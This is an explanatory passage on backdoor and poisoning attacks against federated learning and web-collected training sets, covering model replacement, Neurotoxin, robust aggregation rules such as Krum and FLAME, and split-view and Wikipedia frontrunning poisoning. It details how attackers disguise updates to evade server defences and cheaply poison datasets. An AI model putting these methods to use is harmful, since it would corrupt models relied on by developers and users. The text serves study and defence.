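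To train the car backdoor, the attacker mixes 18 photos of striped cars, labelled "bird", with 640 ordinary images. To train the sentence backdoor, the attacker replaces the end of each passage of ordinary text with the trigger sentence and computes the loss only on the final word. This teaches the model one new completion and changes little else, so X stays close to G.

The image experiments divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 participants and selected 10 per round. The text experiments treated 83,293 Reddit users as participants, with an average of 247 posts each, and selected 100 per round. The scaling factor was 100 in both.

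When one attacker took part in a single round, the attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on the main task did not fall. Ordinary data poisoning failed to plant a backdoor in one round. A single update could also plant ten sentence backdoors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%, while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

The image results are based on very few photos. CIFAR-10 contains only 21 suitable photos of striped cars, and the researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three they had held back. They also gave every striped car to the attacker, so no honest participant had a correctly labelled one. They reported that the attack still works when honest participants have similar images, but that the backdoor does not last as long.

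In a second set of experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the participants and attacked whenever the server selected one of them. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of participants had the same average success rate over 100 rounds as data poisoning with 20%.

On Reddit, model replacement needed 0.01% of participants, or about eight people, for an average success rate of 50%. The server would select one of the eight only about once in 100 rounds. The paper gives two figures for the share of participants that data poisoning needs for a similar effect, 2.5% (about 2,100 people) in its results section and 0.5% (400 out of 80,000) in its introduction. Model replacement therefore needed either 250 or 50 times fewer participants.

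Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, found that attackers needed to control a much larger share of participants. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and tried to make the model read 7s by 30 chosen writers as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest participants have correctly labelled examples of the targeted images. Even without a defence, the attack was less effective when the attacker controlled less than 1% of participants. In a system of ten million phones, a size they considered realistic, 1% would be 100,000 phones.

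Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of backdoor. Few people type about pasta from Astoria, so honest participants have hardly any data that conflict with that backdoor, but they did have correctly labeled 7s from the chosen writers. Sun and colleagues also found that targeting more writers made the attack harder. A few compromised phones may therefore be enough to change a rare completion, but not how the model handles common inputs.

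### Training an update to look ordinary

An update 100 times larger than the backdoor requires would be conspicuous if the server could see it. Secure aggregation prevents that, but some systems may not use it, and future versions might include a check for unusual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore added a penalty for looking unusual to the attacker's loss:

L = α·L_class + (1 − α)·L_ano

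L_class is the usual classification loss on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored examples. L_ano measures how unusual the model would look under the server's check, for example by its distance from the current shared model. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. The attacker has to know or guess what the server checks.

The method can work because many different settings of a network's millions of weights produce the same backdoor. Suppose a backdoor works whenever the weights a and b rise by a total of 1, and honest updates often change a but almost never b. The classification loss is the same whether the attacker raises a by 1, raises b by 1 or raises each by 0.5. But the penalty is lowest when only a changes, so training finds that solution. If every version of the backdoor looks somewhat unusual, a lower α makes the update less suspicious but the backdoor weaker.

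If the server checks only the size of an update, the attacker can train the backdoored model without a penalty and scale up the update as far as the limit allows. Suppose the difference X − G has a length of 0.5, full replacement requires multiplying it by 100, and the server rejects any update longer than 20. The attacker can then multiply by only 40, which moves the shared model 40% of the way to X. Three compromised phones in the same round could together supply the whole change.

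The choice of sentence also affects the size of the update. With "pasta from Astoria is delicious", the scaled update had a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" halved it to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. A model learns to complete an unusual phrase with a common word more easily than a common phrase with an unusual word.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that malicious updates far from the average are easier to detect, but that backdoors planted with updates close to the average are easier to remove by fine-tuning on clean data.

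### Boosting only the malicious part

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied a narrower attack, usually on one chosen input. In their main example, one malicious participant among ten tries to make the shared model classify a particular photo of a sandal as a sneaker. Bhagoji and colleagues scaled up only the part of the attacker's update that teaches the false label, whereas model replacement also scales up what the attacker's model has learned from ordinary data.

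After a few rounds, the shared model gave the false label with high confidence and still worked well on other images. But the malicious participant's own model was much less accurate than the shared one, so a server that could inspect it might reject it. The researchers added two terms to the attacker's loss: the ordinary loss on correctly labelled data, and the distance between the attacker's update and the honest participants' average update in the previous round. With these terms, the attacker's submission passed an accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

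To pass in almost every round, the attacker pursues the two goals in separate steps. The attacker takes one step towards the false label and scales it up, then takes ten steps that improve ordinary accuracy and reduce the distance from the earlier average. This cycle repeats, with the ten steps repairing the damage from each scaled-up step before the next scaled-up step.

Data poisoning failed completely in the same set-up, even when the malicious participant trained on 1,000 copies of the sandal labelled "sneaker". Chen and colleagues succeeded with just five near-copies of a face photo in ordinary centralized training. In federated learning, the copies influence only one participant's update, which the server averages with nine others.

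The two teams criticised each other's methods. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that model replacement is ineffective before the shared model converges. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that Bhagoji and colleagues' attack makes the model forget quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. Both objections seem to have some merit. Model replacement relies on honest updates nearly cancelling out, which doesn't happen early in training. Bhagoji and colleagues ran at most 50 rounds, and in the ten-participant version the attacker was present throughout.

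Bhagoji and colleagues also found a partial remedy for the early rounds. The attacker assumes that the other participants' updates will resemble those of the previous round and allows for them, rather than ignoring them. In the version with alternating steps, this raised the shared model's confidence in the false label from 34% to 89% by the third round.

### Why backdoors fade

Federated models often keep training after an attacker has left, and later honest updates can erase a backdoor. In the 2018 experiments, even a weak backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also planted the same sentence backdoor at different points in 10,000 rounds of training. Honest updates quickly erased backdoors planted in the earliest rounds, when those updates were large and similar, but backdoors planted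 after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

The two-weight knife filter from the start shows one reason for forgetting. Photos without stickers don't affect the sticker's weight, v, so they leave the backdoor in place. But if a participant has a correctly labelled photo of a knife with a sticker, training on it raises v and weakens the backdoor.

The Reddit model resembles this toy case. About 94% of its weights belong to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a participant changes only the embeddings of words in their own posts. If the trigger is rare, the weights for its words hardly change. In most networks, however, the backdoor and the ordinary task share many weights, so honest training can damage the backdoor even if the trigger never appears in honest participants' data.

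One way to make a backdoor last is to target inputs that honest participants rarely have. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes these edge-case backdoors as targeting inputs that seem easy to classify but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. Later experiments used, for example, photos of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck".

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, looked for rarely changed weights instead of rare inputs. They relied on the observation that a small number of weights account for most of the change in a typical update. Their attack adds one step to the attacker's training:

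1. Take the shared model's overall change in the previous round.
2. Find the weights that changed most, for example the top 1%.
3. Train the backdoor as usual, but leave those weights alone.

Suppose the last round changed five weights by 0.9, 0.02, −0.4, 0.01 and 0.03. The attacker avoids the first and third and puts the backdoor into the other three. If the next rounds resemble the last, honest updates will barely disturb the backdoor. Avoiding too many weights makes the backdoor harder to learn, so the attacker can exclude only a small share of them.

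Zhang and colleagues defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds it keeps working more than half the time after the attacker leaves. On Reddit text, a backdoor planted without the extra step had a lifespan of 11 rounds and stopped working after 24. With the extra step, its lifespan was 67 rounds, and it still worked occasionally after 170. The lifespan increased most for the hardest trigger, a single common word, from 32 rounds to 122. Across their tasks, the extra step mostly made lifespans two to five times longer.

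These attackers took part in at least 40 rounds, with one compromised device in each, because the ordinary attack needed that many to plant all the backdoors reliably. The server capped the size of every update, which is probably why one round was not enough. Neurotoxin makes an existing attack last longer, but it doesn't help an attacker who can't plant the backdoor.

Later papers report longer-lasting backdoors, though the size of the improvement depends on how the data are distributed. *Chameleon* (2023) reports that its own attack lasted 661 rounds and Neurotoxin 112 when participants' data were fairly similar, but 261 and 230 when the data were less evenly distributed. The attack in *SPA* (2025) makes the internal features of triggered inputs resemble those of the target class, much as feature collision does. Its success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attackers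 had left.

The timing of the attack may also affect how long a backdoor lasts. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), backdoors from attackers who took part continuously became strong but settled below a 25% success rate within 53 rounds of the attack ending. Backdoors from occasional, gradual attacks took 250 rounds to settle that low. One of these had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds, so a sharp drop in a backdoor's success rate doesn't mean that further honest training will remove the rest.

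## Protecting the federated server

Model replacement works because the server averages whatever it receives, so a defender can start by changing how the server combines updates. Robust aggregation rules are meant to limit the influence of malicious participants. Many come from distributed computing, where engineers call a machine "Byzantine" if it may behave arbitrarily because of a fault or an attack.

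### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that one malicious participant who knows the other updates can set a weighted average of the updates to any value. The server could instead adopt the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding participants can defeat that rule. One submits an update far from the rest, which drags the average towards it. The other submits the new average, which the server adopts because it has the smallest total distance.

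Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, ignores distant updates. Suppose the server receives n updates, at most f of them malicious.

1. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest total and discards the rest.

For example, suppose four honest participants submit −1.0, −0.4, 0.5 and 1.2 for one weight, and an attacker submits 0.1. With n = 5 and f = 1, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The attacker's nearest neighbours are 0.5 and −0.4, at squared distances of 0.16 and 0.25, which gives a score of 0.41. The lowest honest score is 0.61, for −0.4, so Krum selects the attacker's update.

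The value 0.1 is harmless because it is close to the honest average of 0.075. But Krum adopts the attacker's whole update, which can include harmful changes to other weights. Suppose that, in the two-weight knife filter, the attacker also lowers the sticker's weight, v, by 0.4. Honest participants have no photos with stickers, so they don't change v. The attacker's total rises to 0.73 and the lowest honest total rises to 0.77, so Krum still selects the attacker's update and v falls by 0.4. Averaging would have lowered v by only 0.08.

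Krum's guarantee doesn't cover this example. It requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, which is true here. It also requires all honest updates to be independent estimates of the same gradient and to vary little compared with its size. For one weight, five participants and one attacker, the gradient must be more than 4.2 times the standard deviation of the honest updates. Here the standard deviation is about 0.8 and the average is only 0.075. Phones that hold different people's data are likely to violate this condition too, especially late in training, when the gradient is small.

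In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value submitted for each weight. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example, the median changes the first weight by 0.1, and the trimmed mean changes it by about 0.07 when one value is dropped at each end. Both rules leave v unchanged, so this backdoor fails.

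The median needs an honest majority, and the trimmed mean must drop at least as large a share from each end as the attacker controls. Yin and colleagues also assumed that all participants draw their data from the same distribution. If m machines hold n examples each and a share α of the machines is malicious, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The second term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as more machines join, but the first doesn't. With 100 machines, 100 examples on each and 10% of the machines malicious, the two terms are equal. The trimmed mean achieves this order of error for a class of convex losses, and so does the median if each machine has enough data. Both results also assume limits on how skewed or heavy-tailed the gradients can be. Without such limits, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and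 Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million weights.

The median can also fail when attackers are in the minority. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest machines submit −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones submit −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The same paper proves that if the attackers know the honest updates and all submit the same small negative multiple of the honest average, Krum can select that multiple.

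Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested both kinds of rule in 2018. In a round with 1,000 participants, the honest updates were widely scattered. An attacker could submit several copies of a backdoored model close to the current shared model, where updates were densest. Krum was then very likely to select one of these copies, even if the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the participants. The attacker no longer had to scale up the update, because Krum did not average it with the others.

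Median aggregation protects against model replacement, but it reduced the accuracy of word prediction from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Part of the loss probably comes from less common words. If fewer than half the participants in a round use a word, the median change to its embedding is zero, so the model learns nothing about that word from the participants who do use it.

### Staying within the honest spread

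Early defences mostly looked for large changes. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed that many small, coordinated changes can be more effective. Their attack relies on the natural differences between honest participants' updates.

Suppose 24 of 50 participants are malicious. They need two honest participants to form a majority of 26. If the honest values for a weight follow a normal distribution, about 4% of them, or two in 50, lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average. The attackers all submit a value at about that point, and with two honest values beyond it, theirs becomes the median. They can estimate the average and the standard deviation from their own data, because everyone's data come from the same distribution.

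The attackers plant a backdoor by training for it while keeping every weight within the range the defence accepts. Baruch and colleagues tested this with 51 participants, 12 of them malicious (24%), and identically distributed data. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image. They also tested Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then takes their trimmed mean.

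| Rule | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 59.6% | Not applicable |
| Plain averaging | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

Plain averaging did best because the 39 honest participants diluted the small changes, whereas the other rules gave the attackers' values more weight. Averaging still isn't safe, because a stronger version of the attack succeeded against it 100% of the time on handwritten digits, and one participant could always use model replacement. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could assign one device to attack averaging and the rest to attack the robust rules.

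The attack needs a large share of the participants. An attacker might plausibly control 12 of 51 machines in a small computing cluster, but the same share of a keyboard app's users would be millions of phones.

### Clipping and noise

Norm clipping limits the length of every update instead of trying to identify malicious ones. The server sets a maximum length S and multiplies any longer update u by S/‖u‖, so if S is 3, an update of length 100 shrinks to 3% of its length. The server may also add a small random number to each weight of the combined update, which can mask what remains of a backdoor. With enough noise, the two steps provide differential privacy for whole participants rather than single examples. Clipping requires most honest updates to be shorter than S, but participants don't need to have similar data.

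Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried both steps on word prediction, again with 1,000 participants in a round. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them (5%). It worked much better for some backdoor sentences than for others, and five of the ten needed updates longer than the limit of 15 used in the noise tests. Tighter limits and more noise stopped the backdoor but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

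Sun and colleagues were more optimistic in 2019. In their tests on handwritten digits, described earlier, the server selected 30 writers per round. One attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to controlling 3.3% of all participants. The attacker knew the limit and trained an update to stay within it.

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. At that limit, one participant in 30 can move the shared model by at most 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little noise, far less than privacy would require, weakened the attack further. Sun and colleagues gave no general method for choosing the limit or the noise, and they acknowledged that a better attack might exist.

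Their result didn't carry over fully to text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the approach on other datasets. With a limit of 10, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked about 60% to 70% of the time. With a limit of 15, a backdoor in a classifier of tweets worked about 43% of the time, and adding noise reduced this to 35%.

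### Rare inputs

Unlike Sun and colleagues, *Attack of the Tails* tested attacks on inputs that honest participants were unlikely to have at all, such as the Southwest Airlines planes mentioned earlier. In another test, the attacker taught a sentiment classifier to label positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

The image experiment had 200 participants, ten per round, with one attacker in every tenth round, so the attacker supplied about 1% of all updates. The paper tested five defences: clipping, clipping with noise, Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several updates chosen by Krum) and a rule based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. An attacker who controlled the training process could get past all five by repeatedly pulling its model back to within a set distance of the shared model. Krum even strengthened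 the attack, because whenever it selected the backdoored model, it adopted that model whole.

An attacker who could change only the data was less successful. Training on the poisoned photos produced unusually large updates, which Krum and Multi-Krum usually rejected. But clipping and the geometric median failed to stop the attack, and Multi-Krum also failed in the tweet experiment.

The defences that rejected the attacker also rejected honest people with unusual data. In one test, ten honest participants had correctly labelled photos of Southwest planes. Krum never selected an update from any of them, and Multi-Krum selected one only when several of the ten took part in the same round. In another test, an honest participant had 588 correctly labelled photos of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this participant, and the shared model was bad at recognising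 WOW planes.

*Attack of the Tails* also gives a theoretical reason to doubt clipping. It proves that, under mild conditions, if a small change to an input can fool a model, a comparably small change to the weights can plant a backdoor for the original input. In the one-weight knife filter, if w = 1, a knife photo with x = 0.8 scores 0.8. A seller could lower the score to 0.4 by reducing x to 0.4, while an attacker could get the same score without changing the photo by reducing w to 0.5. Changing w would affect every knife photo, but a network with millions of weights leaves more room to change the answer for one unusual input and little else. A server might therefore have to limit the size of updates so tightly that honest ones couldn't teach the model much either.

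### How many phones a real attacker controls

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that researchers had exaggerated the threat by giving attackers too many participants. Some had assumed that an attacker controlled up to 25% of participants, which would be 250 million phones for Google's keyboard app, with its roughly one billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1% of participants practical for an attacker who poisons data on phones, and 0.01% for one who controls the training software.

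Their experiments tested availability attacks, not backdoors. The table shows accuracy under plain averaging, with no defence.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Model poisoning still reduced accuracy by about ten points on the handwritten characters. But with a robust rule, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than 1% even when 1% of participants were malicious. Clipping protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

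Shejwalkar and colleagues also compared how much the rules reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 when participants' data differed. Clipping and the trimmed mean matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, because it discards almost everything the participants have learned.

These results don't settle the dispute over backdoors, which can require far fewer malicious participants. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, model replacement worked about half the time when the attacker controlled 0.01% of participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. However, the server in that experiment had no defence.

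A defence appears to improve the server's odds. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and each round uses 1,000 phones, a round contains 0.1 malicious phones on average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 50 in one round to overcome clipping and noise, and the chance of random selection producing that many is practically zero. A slower attack on rare inputs remains a danger, because honest participants seldom correct the model on those inputs. *Attack of the Tails* found that infrequent attacks slowed the backdoor but didn't prevent it if training continued long enough. However, the lowest malicious share it tested was 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

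### FLAME and its successors

Researchers have also combined several defences. FLAME, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues presented in 2022, has three steps:

1. Group the updates by direction, keep the largest group and reject the rest.
2. Clip the remaining updates to a common length.
3. Add noise to the combined model.

Each step deals with attacks that the others might miss. Scaling up an update doesn't change its direction, so the first step may miss a replacement attack that points roughly the same way as honest updates. Clipping limits the effect of such an attack. The noise is meant to remove what is left, and the server needs less of it because the first two steps have limited the damage. The first step assumes that most participants are honest and that their updates point in similar directions.

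*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) retested FLAME and several newer defences along with its own. Twenty participants took part in every round, and four of them (20%) were malicious. The tests covered an ordinary backdoor, one whose trigger the attackers divided among themselves, and Neurotoxin. In the table, "even" means every participant had a similar mix of CIFAR-10 classes, and "uneven" means the mix varied between participants. Accuracy and attack success are averages over the three attacks.

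| Defence | Clean accuracy, even | Attack success, even | Clean accuracy, uneven | Attack success, uneven | Honest updates flagged, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 72.7% | 90.1% | 81.9% | Not applicable |
| FLAME | 88.6% | 0.7% | 83.3% | 1.8% | 32% |
| AlignIns (2025) | 91.0% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 60.7% | 40–42% |
| SPMC (2025) | 91.9% | 76.4% | 89.7% | 79.4% | 7% |
| FedSurrogate | 91.2% | 0.4% | 87.7% | 1.8% | 5–9% |

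AlignIns, which checks the directions and signs of the updates, nearly eliminated the backdoors when participants had similar data but often failed when their data differed. FLAME stopped the attacks in both cases, but it rejected about a third of the honest updates when the data differed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FLAME lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 56.8%. SPMC, which gives more weight to participants who agree with one another, barely helped in either case.

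FedSurrogate is designed to avoid rejecting honest participants. In each round, it finds the layers in which updates differ most in direction, because a backdoor tends to affect only a few layers. It groups participants using only those layers, then checks the grouping against each participant's behaviour over many rounds. If an update still looks malicious, the server replaces its suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted participant and gives the modified update less weight.

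Abacha and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at specific layers. They designed two of these with full knowledge of the defence, training the malicious updates to point in nearly the same direction as honest ones. None of the three attacks succeeded more than 2.6% of the time. An independent team might find a stronger attack, since this team had no incentive to break its own defence. The defence also broke down as the attackers approached a majority. The attack success rate was 15% when they controlled 40% of participants and 75% when they controlled 45%.

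A federation of 20 participants resembles a group of hospitals or banks more than a network of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought model poisoning unlikely in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Abacha and colleagues tested federations of up to 100 participants, and the attack success rate stayed below 2.5%. But a phone that takes part once in thousands of rounds would leave the server little history to check.

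*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger federation of 300 participants, with 40 per round and up to 30% of them malicious. Each participant has photos of only some kinds of traffic sign. The paper's defence, FedBBA, projects the updates onto a line chosen to make outliers stand out. It also keeps a reputation score for each participant and gives less weight to those with low scores.

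With FedBBA, the backdoors worked 1.1% to 11% of the time at the end of training, compared with 100% with plain averaging and 24% to 76% with two other defences. In a separate test of FedBBA's settings, they worked 16% of the time with the chosen setting and up to 45% with others, so the results seem to depend on careful tuning. The attackers adjusted how much of their data to poison in response to the defence, but Wehbi and colleagues did not test attackers who disguised their updates to evade the detector.

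### Limiting updates the server can't see

FLAME, FedSurrogate and FedBBA all examine individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. Clipping also becomes harder to enforce. The server can instruct each phone to clip its own update before hiding it, but a malicious phone can skip that step.

Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a hidden number lies within set limits. RoFL is a system that applies this idea to federated learning. A simplified version works as follows:

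1. For each number in its update, the phone sends a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope. The server can't read the number, and the phone can't change it later.
2. The phone proves that each number is within the limit. For example, it can write the number in binary and prove that every digit is 0 or 1, without revealing which. A number with four binary digits can't exceed 15.
3. The server combines all the phones' commitments into a commitment to their total and checks that it matches the total from secure aggregation. A phone therefore can't prove one number and submit another.

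In the earlier example of secure aggregation, phone C raised the total from 11 to 47 by entering 40 instead of 4. With a limit of 15, the proof for 40 would fail, and C could raise the total to at most 22. Limiting the length of a whole update requires another proof about the sum of its squared numbers.

Such proofs take a lot of computation for a model with millions of weights, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues described efficient versions as an open research problem. The proofs also protect no better than clipping does, because an update that plants a backdoor for a rare input passes the check if it is short enough.

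The server can also leave aggregation unchanged and repair the finished model. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) adapts the pruning of inactive neurons to a server that cannot access the training data. Each participant ranks the neurons in one layer by how active they are on its own data, and the server averages the rankings and removes the least active neurons first. A malicious participant can submit a false ranking to protect the backdoor, so in a second version each participant only votes to keep or remove each neuron.

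Pruning removed a backdoor that made the model read a 9 as a 1, but not one that made it read a 9 as a 5, apparently because the second used the same neurons as ordinary classification. Wu and colleagues therefore also limited extreme weights. On a dataset of clothing photos, the combined method cut the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.9% but reduced clean accuracy by 5.5%. With extra training after pruning, clean accuracy fell by only 1.7%, but the backdoors worked 6.4% of the time.

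## Planting poison in datasets collected from the web

A participant in federated learning sends updates straight to the server, but someone who wants to poison a model trained on web data must first get the poison into the training set. Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can do this. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do it. One exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses, and the other exploits scheduled copies of sites that anyone can edit.

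### Three images in three million

If an attack had to poison 1% of a dataset of 400 million images, it would require four million poisoned images. Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that attacks on some models require far fewer. They attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions instead of from labels.

CLIP contains two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training moves each image's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. To classify a photo, the user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a knife" and "a photo of a cushion" and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the photo's.

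To get one particular photo classified as a basketball, the attacker adds copies of it with captions that mention basketballs. The captions need to vary because training can match a photo to a caption by moving either embedding, and moving the photo's embedding is easier than moving those of many different captions. For a backdoor, the attacker uses different photos that all contain the same small patch.

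Carlini and Terzis tested this on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned images. With three poisoned images, the model picked the attacker's label for the target photo from 1,000 possible labels 40% of the time. With 300 (0.01% of the dataset), a backdoor triggered by a patch covering less than 1% of the picture worked 50% of the time. The number of poisoned images seemed to matter more than their share. A backdoor planted with 300 images was about equally strong whether the dataset contained 50,000 images or three million, though one planted with 75 weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. Nobody checks such datasets by hand, so the attacker doesn't need clean-label poison.

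### Buying an address that is already on the list

LAION-400M, a dataset used to train image models, is a list of about 400 million image addresses and captions. Its maintainers don't distribute the images, because doing so would take up a lot of storage and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads them from the original websites, perhaps years later. If a website's owner has stopped paying for its domain name, someone else can register the name and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content.

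They measured how much of ten datasets was on expired domains, and how much an attacker with $1,000 could control.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
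| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (roughly 41,000) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000) for about $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

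An attacker can poison only copies downloaded after the attack begins. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues registered six expired domains from each one, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, including at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month.

The attacker here controls the images but not the captions, unlike the attacker in the 2021 experiments. To test whether that was enough, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target photos, they found 1,000 images whose captions contained the wrong label they wanted and replaced those images with the target photo. A CLIP model trained on this copy gave six of the ten photos the wrong label, with only 0.00025% of the dataset poisoned per photo. In a parallel test, a content filter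 for an image generator classified nine of ten harmless photos as unsafe. In each test, an attacker could have bought all the necessary domains for $1,000.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this. They looked for domains that had changed both owner and pictures, and the only match in Conceptual Captions 3M was a domain reseller showing advertisements. They searched LAION-400M less thoroughly, examining only a few thousand of the domains that hosted the more than 175 million images that had changed since its release.

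### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot. But the snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. If a false edit is live then, it stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer has corrected the article. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

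The researchers made no edits themselves. From the timing of past snapshots and 18 months of edit records, they estimated that an attacker who tried once on every English article would succeed with 6.5% of them. About a third of reverts came more than an hour after the edit, which leaves an attacker some room for errors in timing. Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would prevent an attack on anything like that scale, but an attacker targeting a few articles could try repeatedly. The researchers found that 22 of 35 other language editions were more vulnerable than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions have more predictable snapshots, and models for those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

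The effect on a model also depends on the rest of its training data. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied text collection. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore affect roughly 0.1% of the Pile.

### Hashes, delays and public records

A hash can stop split-view poisoning. The maintainer computes this fingerprint of each image when listing it, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the download programs in use ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six more datasets published hashes: the four LAION datasets in the table and the two Conceptual Captions datasets. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they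 had logged. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

Developers have a reason to skip the hash check. Of the 3.3 million images originally in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless, since resizing an image or saving it in a new format changes its hash. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

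Hashes also can't help if an image was poisoned before the maintainer computed its hash. Suppose a seller puts a subtly altered cushion photo on a website, and a crawler collects it for a new dataset. The maintainer computes the hash of the poisoned photo, and every later download matches it. The same happens if a domain changes owners before the maintainer computes the hashes. Even researchers who work on defences can't easily rule this out. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a way to remove backdoors from CLIP models, had to assume that a copy of Conceptual Captions downloaded in January 2022 was clean.

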